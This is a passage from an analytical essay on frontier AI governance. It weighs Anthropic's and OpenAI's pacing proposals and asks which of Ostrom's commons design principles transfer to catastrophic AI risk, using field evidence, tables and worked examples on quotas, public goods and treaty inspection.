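Neither commitment to delay applies if several companies build highly capable models at about the same time and one of them has weak safeguards, which may be the most likely case. Anthropic would then have no clear lead, and not all of its competitors would be careful. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it is still free to pause in any circumstances, and the policy adds that it would strongly consider doing so. If risks add up, a delay in this case would still lower the total risk, provided rivals did not react too badly.

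Anthropic has also limited its own use of the marginal-risk argument. If it finds that the industry's total risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by its own small contribution, it must explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major part in the decision, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its marginal contribution is small. This helps when two equally dangerous models each look harmless compared with the other, because Anthropic would at least disclose the danger.

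### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay in which he explains that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

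Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that Anthropic's postponement of one training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly low. The delay is so short because Anthropic did not stop its other research.

Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects more from this wait than from the training delay.

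| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| **14-day wait, throughout the period of rapid progress** | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| **60- to 90-day wait** | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one held back. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

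These estimates measure how much the steps delay the frontier, which is a fair test of a policy whose stated aim is to slow it. They leave out any reduction in Anthropic's own risk. If six weeks of work on security and alignment cut that risk from 1% to 0.8%, the total in the five-developer example would fall from 4.9% to 4.7%, even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. A developer acting alone may have more control over how safely it builds a model than over when the industry will be able to build one.

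Lifland would go much further and have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it was serious about an agreement to slow down. The pause's success would depend on China's reaction. If talks failed, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei rejects stopping as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That reason concerns who ends up with the technology, so it would hold even if a pause lowered the risk of catastrophe.

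### Limits that everyone would share

Also on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. An agreement like this could remove most of the uncertainty about how rivals would react, because every developer would know in advance when the others had to stop.

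It would also require a measure that developers could check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued in reply that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expects such a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

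If Kaplan is right, a company could stay below the limit while its models became more dangerous, and a rival that really held back would be nearly as alone in doing so as it is now. Kaplan nevertheless offered to work with OpenAI and published Anthropic's own figures on the measure.

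## Which lessons from well-governed commons carry over

AI developers who agreed on shared limits and checked one another's compliance would be doing roughly what Ostrom's fishers and irrigators did. But those communities shared resources they could use up, and they themselves suffered when their rules failed. How useful each of Ostrom's eight design principles is for frontier AI depends on how much it relies on conditions like these.

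### The eight principles in the field

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) collected studies of communities that manage forests, fisheries, irrigation systems and pastures, all published after Ostrom's book. They coded 91 studies and 77 cases. Where a case gave enough detail, they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and which of Ostrom's principles were present. They split three of the principles into two parts each.

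The success rates below follow from their counts. The last column names the feature of a common-pool resource on which each principle mainly relies.

| Principle | Success with it | Success without it | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1a. Clear rules on who may use the resource** | 79% (31 of 39) | 8% (2 of 24) | A bounded group of users |
| **1b. Clear limits to the resource itself** | 71% (22 of 31) | 36% (4 of 11) | A stock that use depletes |
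| **2a. Limits on use that suit local conditions** | 80% (20 of 25) | 0% (0 of 5) | A stock that use depletes |
| **2b. Benefits in proportion to contributions** | 92% (11 of 12) | 10% (1 of 10) | A stock that use depletes |
| **3. Users can help change the rules** | 74% (20 of 27) | 27% (6 of 22) | Users who bear the damage |
| **4a. Monitors check the resource and its users** | 76% (32 of 42) | 14% (3 of 21) | Visible decline |
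| **4b. Monitors answer to the users** | 96% (27 of 28) | 20% (2 of 10) | Users who bear the damage |
| **5. Penalties that start small and rise** | 65% (13 of 20) | 25% (4 of 16) | Repeated chances to learn |
| **6. Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes** | 76% (26 of 34) | 25% (2 of 8) | A bounded group of users |
| **7. Governments let users make their own rules** | 68% (28 of 41) | 30% (3 of 10) | Users who bear the damage |
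| **8. Small groups organised within larger ones** | 68% (27 of 40) | 36% (4 of 11) | Bounded groups of users |

Commons that followed a given principle succeeded more often than those that didn't, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level for every principle except the eighth. The evidence is especially strong for monitors who answer to the users. In one Nepalese forest, villagers paid two guards and supervised their work. In another, local authorities paid the guards and the villagers did not supervise them, and by the end of the study people had begun to cut too much timber there.

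These are correlations, and in some, cause and effect may be reversed. Among 95 community forests in India, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards after the forest had begun to deteriorate. Few cases had information on all the principles, so Cox and colleagues tested each one separately and could not tell which combinations matter.

They also scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73, but the nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33. Many critics found the principles too rigid, especially on boundaries. Herders in the African Sahel, for instance, share overlapping grazing zones and negotiate access as they go. That criticism has some merit, but the field studies mostly support the principles for local resources. None of the 77 cases involved a global resource or a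 dangerous technology.

### The conditions behind the principles

Limits on the use of a resource make sense only if use depletes it. When users know who the other users are, they can make agreements and settle disputes with the same people year after year.

People who share a natural resource can see it decline, so they know when to tighten the rules. Cox and colleagues cite a comparison of four American oyster fisheries in which the two that assessed their stocks appeared more sustainable. Nobody can measure how much of an AI risk budget is left in this way.

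Communities also need time to learn from their mistakes. Some irrigators in northern New Mexico still share water under court agreements more than a century old, which have lasted through many droughts. In plentiful years the irrigators divide the water by how much land each owns, and in dry years they make sure everyone has enough to get by.

Finally, fishers who ruin their fishing ground lose their own livelihoods, which makes it fairly safe to let them write the rules. A developer that causes a global catastrophe also suffers, but nearly all the victims are outside the company.

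### Stern's version for global problems

In *Design principles for global commons*, Stern (2011) asked how well Ostrom's principles apply to global resources and to the risks of new technologies. Stern started from six differences between local and global commons. Frontier AI resembles each kind in some respects.

| | Local commons | Global commons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Area affected** | A forest or watershed | The planet | The planet |
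| **Number of users** | Tens to a few thousand | Millions or billions | About eight frontier developers |
| **Link between use and damage** | Users take the resource on purpose | Damage is a by-product | Risk is a by-product, but developers discuss it openly |
| **Who bears the damage** | Mostly the users | Largely other people | Everyone |
| **Culture and institutions** | Shared | Varied | Similar among American companies, different in China |
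| **Learning from experience** | Good | Limited | Possible from small incidents, perhaps not from a catastrophe |

Stern concluded that most of the principles still apply but are harder to put into practice. The exception is drawing boundaries around the resource and its users, which Stern considered meaningless at a global scale. Although a boundary around everyone exposed to AI risk would be meaningless, a meaningful one could be drawn around the few developers who create the risk.

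Stern was also unsure whether rules could match ecological conditions across a whole planet, but gave one promising example. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that a country's total emissions over 40 years matter more than its emissions in a target year, so a rule suited to the climate would set a 40-year budget. The same reasoning favours a long period for any AI risk budget, because a year in which developers take little risk does not restore the part of the budget they have already used.

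Three of Ostrom's principles needed rewording. In the new wording, the range of people with an interest in the resource should have a meaningful part in making the rules, even if most cannot attend a meeting. Monitors should be independent of the users and answer to everyone affected. Governments should permit local rule-making and also supply knowledge and money to groups that lack them.

Stern added four principles: invest in science, combine scientific analysis with broad public discussion, plan to revise institutions, and use several types of institution at once. Users who can't see signs of decline have to rely on science instead. Stern warned that when the science is uncertain, they may be tempted to act as if the most optimistic forecast were true. An AI company choosing between two estimates of its own risk has the same temptation to act on the lower one.

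Stern used a single list for both depleted resources and dangerous technologies. An earlier report on emerging technologies, *Generic Lessons about Risks*, was more cautious. It observed that commons research usually deals with what people take out of the environment, while risk assessment usually deals with what they put in, and suggested that commons theory might need changes before it could fully apply to public hazards.

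The difference matters most for quotas. A fishery that catches less than its stock can replace is wasting food, so it has a reason to fill its quota. But nobody benefits from risk itself, so a developer that could build an equally useful model with half the risk should do so, even if its quota allows more.

### What transfers under each classification

The next table applies the eight principles to frontier AI under each of the four classifications. The first column of verdicts assumes that somebody has set a shared risk budget, and the second covers public goods whose supply is the sum of everyone's contributions.

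| Principle | Depletable commons | Global public good | Weakest-link good | Shared bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Control of entry** | Transfers. Each new developer leaves less for the others | Does not transfer. Another beneficiary takes nothing away | Altered. Only careless developers need keeping out | Altered. Limits apply to those who create risk, not those exposed to it |
| **2. Suitable limits and fair shares** | Transfers, if someone can measure use | Altered. Developers share costs, since there are no units to ration | Altered. One minimum standard replaces individual shares | Altered. Charges follow the risk each developer creates |
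| **3. No exclusion of affected people from rule-making** | Altered. Outsiders bear risk that developers use up | Altered. Billions benefit, so they need representatives | Altered. The least able developers must also take part | Altered. Most people at risk are not developers |
| **4. Monitoring** | Altered. Monitors have to estimate use | Altered. Monitors check contributions | Altered. Monitors look for the weakest developer | Altered. Monitors answer to the people at risk |
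| **5. Rising sanctions** | Altered. They suit small overruns, but large ones need a halt | Transfers. They can discourage free-riding | Altered. A heavy fine could weaken the developer that most needs to improve | Altered. They suit minor breaches, but no penalty can follow extinction |
| **6. Settling disputes** | Transfers. Developers will argue over shares | Transfers. Contributors will argue over costs | Transfers. A stalled dispute can leave everyone exposed | Altered. Disputes need settling before a dangerous step |
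| **7. Freedom to make their own rules** | Altered. Developers may divide the budget but not set its size | Transfers. Extra contributions harm nobody | Altered. Groups may exceed the minimum but not lower it | Does not transfer. Developers could leave outsiders to bear the damage |
| **8. Nested organisation** | Transfers. National limits can divide a global one | Transfers. Efforts at every level add up | Altered. One gap at any level can undo the rest | Altered. Without a global minimum, risk moves to the laxest country |

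Nearly all of the eight principles need altering in the shared-bad column, while four stay intact in the public-good column. The two columns can describe the same payoffs, but they differ because people who contribute to safety rarely hurt anyone by organising, whereas people who create danger may organise to protect their right to continue.

### How much the classification decides

Quotas are the best evidence that the lessons that carry over depend on how AI risk is classified, because a regulator can't allot shares of risk without a ceiling on the total. A regulator can still divide the cost of safety work in proportion to revenue or risk, so the fairness half of Ostrom's second principle applies even without subtractability.

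Trial and error is a less reliable way to find good rules when a bad failure would be final. Suppose a community tries ten new rules, each with an independent 20% chance of failing badly. If it can recover from bad failures, it can expect to suffer two and keep the eight rules that work. If any bad failure would be final, it has only an 11% chance of getting through all ten trials.

Excludability and subtractability do not determine whether people survive a failure. Damage to the ozone layer was a shared bad, and governments had time to notice it and act. A small fishery is a common-pool resource, and one terrible season can destroy it. A regulator can therefore use the classification to rule out quotas, but not to judge whether it is safe to experiment.

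In *Generalizing the core design principles for the efficacy of groups*, Wilson, Ostrom and Cox (2013) went further, arguing that the principles apply to nearly any group whose members have to cooperate. They based this on an evolutionary theory that selfish individuals tend to do better than generous ones within a group, but cooperative groups tend to do better than selfish groups. Monitoring, fair shares and sanctions make it hard for members to gain at one another's expense, so they gain mainly by helping the group succeed.

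Their examples include schools, where there is no stock to deplete. One was a programme in Binghamton, New York, for teenagers who had failed at least three classes the previous year. Its designers deliberately applied the principles. Students had a shared base, helped to choose some activities and faced penalties that started small. At the end of the year they did about as well in state exams as the city's average high school student, and much better than a randomly assigned comparison group.

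This is good evidence that a group can benefit from the principles without a depletable resource. It is weaker evidence for any single principle, because the programme also made lessons more enjoyable and gave the students a safer environment. Wilson and colleagues call for more systematic study.

They also changed the second principle to generalise it. Their version extends the part about fairness, so that groups should reward members for what they contribute. It leaves out Ostrom's limits on when, where and how much people may take, which is the part that depends on depletion. Their argument is therefore compatible with the view that quotas need a subtractable resource.

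A bigger difficulty is that the principles help a group achieve its own goals, whatever those are. Frontier developers who followed all eight might cooperate effectively to hide near misses from the public. And if cooperation spreads because cooperative groups defeat their rivals, American developers who learned to work together might race harder against Chinese ones. The group would have to include the main competitors in both countries, and its goals would have to include the safety of people outside it.

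Wilson and colleagues accept that some groups can do without many of the principles, such as close relatives or people in an emergency where cooperation brings huge benefits and cheating brings almost none. Preventing an AI catastrophe would also bring huge benefits, but a developer that cheated could gain billions of dollars, so the emergency exception doesn't cover the AI industry.

Inge Kaul, an economist who helped develop the idea of global public goods, raises another objection. In a passage reproduced in Nautilus Institute's *What are global public goods?*, she and Ronald Mendoza argue that few global public goods are public by nature, as the ozone layer is. Most are public because of policy choices, including decisions to open borders and harmonise rules. On this view, a government can sometimes choose a remedy first and then change the good to suit it.

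Governments and funders can change many of the inputs to AI safety from one type of good to another. A law could create a risk budget and make quotas usable, and a funder could turn a secret safety method into a public good by paying for its publication. *Collective Action and Public Participation in AI* (Kouper, Jolley and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes AI as a club, private or public good depending on the context. But protection from a global catastrophe is a public good by nature, like the ozone layer, so governments have much less choice over how to classify it.

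### Ostrom's principles applied to AI

Some writers have applied Ostrom's principles to AI, mostly to problems other than catastrophe. Garrido-Merchán pairs each of the eight principles with each of five types of resource and examines which of the 40 combinations different institutions cover. A group of health organisations that trains a shared model without pooling raw data tends to have clear membership, good monitoring and joint decisions, but weak sanctions. A public computing centre tends to have good monitoring and legal recognition, but gives its users little say in the rules.

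He argues that shared AI resources last longer when a community pools several types at once. For example, releasing a model's weights does little to change who holds power if a few companies still own the chips needed to run it.

This is a sensible use of Ostrom's work, because the resources are subtractable in some respects. But governing them well doesn't make the resulting models safe. A cooperative could share its chips fairly, consult all its members and still train a dangerous model, and publishing more weights could add to the risk. Monitoring is probably the most useful overlap. If a community records how much computing each member uses in order to share it fairly, a safety inspector could also check those records.

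P2P Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons* quotes a study by David Rozas and co-authors, who argue that two of Stern's difficulties with global commons do not apply to Wikipedia and large open-source software projects. Copying does not deplete digital resources, and the communities that run them have found ways to learn from experience. Shared safety research should have the same advantages, but the release of a dangerous model does not, because no one can recall published weights the way volunteers can reverse a bad edit to an encyclopedia.

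*In search of a global governance mechanism for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2025 article in the journal Global Public Policy and Governance, comes closer to addressing catastrophic risk. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the company OwnYourAI, the article covers the failure of the United States, China and the European Union to cooperate, and lists existential risks among the dangers. The article classes global AI governance as non-excludable, because any of the three can try to shape it, and as rivalrous, because only one can dominate. It recommends Ostrom's principles, with several independent but connected institutions rather than a single world authority.

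The recommendation is better than the classification. Dominance is certainly rivalrous, but if the three agreed on a rule for testing models, China could follow it without leaving less of it for the European Union. Quotas also couldn't settle a contest for dominance, because the three can't all dominate. There are stronger arguments for several connected institutions, chiefly that no world government exists to run a single one.

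Calling AI a commons doesn't always lead to commons remedies. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) warns that ungoverned AI could produce a "tragedy of the commons", in which humanity loses its ability to adapt to rapid change. But it advises the UN to build norms and consensus, partly because the UN has little capacity for technical oversight. That advice may be sound, but it has little to do with the commons comparison.

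### Remedies where the commons lessons fail

Weakest-link goods need a minimum standard and help for whoever cannot meet it. Suppose five developers guard equally dangerous models, and a thief has a 10% chance of success against each of four developers and a 40% chance against the fifth. If the thief picks the easiest target, bringing the fifth developer up to the others' level cuts the chance of a theft from 40% to 10%. After that, the chance falls further only if all five improve their security.

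Stern's advice that higher authorities should supply knowledge and money fits this case well. A government could lend security specialists to the weakest company, for example. Companies might neglect security to qualify for help, so the help should come with a deadline, after which a company that still fell short could not keep the model. Health officials trying to eradicate a disease have no such option, because they can't exclude a country that falls short.

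Research that benefits everyone calls for pooled funding. In the earlier example, a safety method costs 20 to develop and is worth 15 to each of five developers, so none of them will pay for it alone. If each pays 4, each comes out 11 ahead. A developer might hope that the other four will cover the cost, but the fund can discourage this by collecting the money only if all five sign, so that a developer that refuses loses its gain of 11. This works less well with many contributors, because a single stubborn one can block the project.

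*5 Strategies to Spur an Inclusive Global AI Governance*, from the Canadian AI research institute Mila, proposes that countries pool talent, resources and computing power for joint projects in areas such as health, education and the environment. Mila expects this to create a form of international monopoly on some kinds of AI research. A similar arrangement for safety could limit how many groups have access to risky methods, but it would also concentrate capability in one place. The pooled fund should probably also help developers pay to apply the research results.

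A shared bad calls for charges, liability or outright limits on those who create it, and a race calls for a treaty that restrains the competitors. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for international bodies, lists enforcing standards or restrictions as one of seven models. *Generic Lessons about Risks* cites the Montreal Protocol and the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as existing examples.

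A treaty of restraint doesn't have to divide a risk budget, so it avoids the hardest measurement problem. If it banned training above a set amount of computing, inspectors would need to check whether anyone had exceeded the limit, but not how risky a particular model was. The amount of computing is a poor measure of danger, so the limit would need regular revision, as Stern recommends for institutions in general.

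Restraint also depends on catching secret violations. Suppose inspectors have an independent 20% chance each month of discovering a forbidden training run. A run that takes six months has a 26% chance of escaping notice, and one that takes two months has a 64% chance. If developers learned to train dangerous models faster, inspectors would need a higher monthly chance of detecting each run to keep the treaty as effective.
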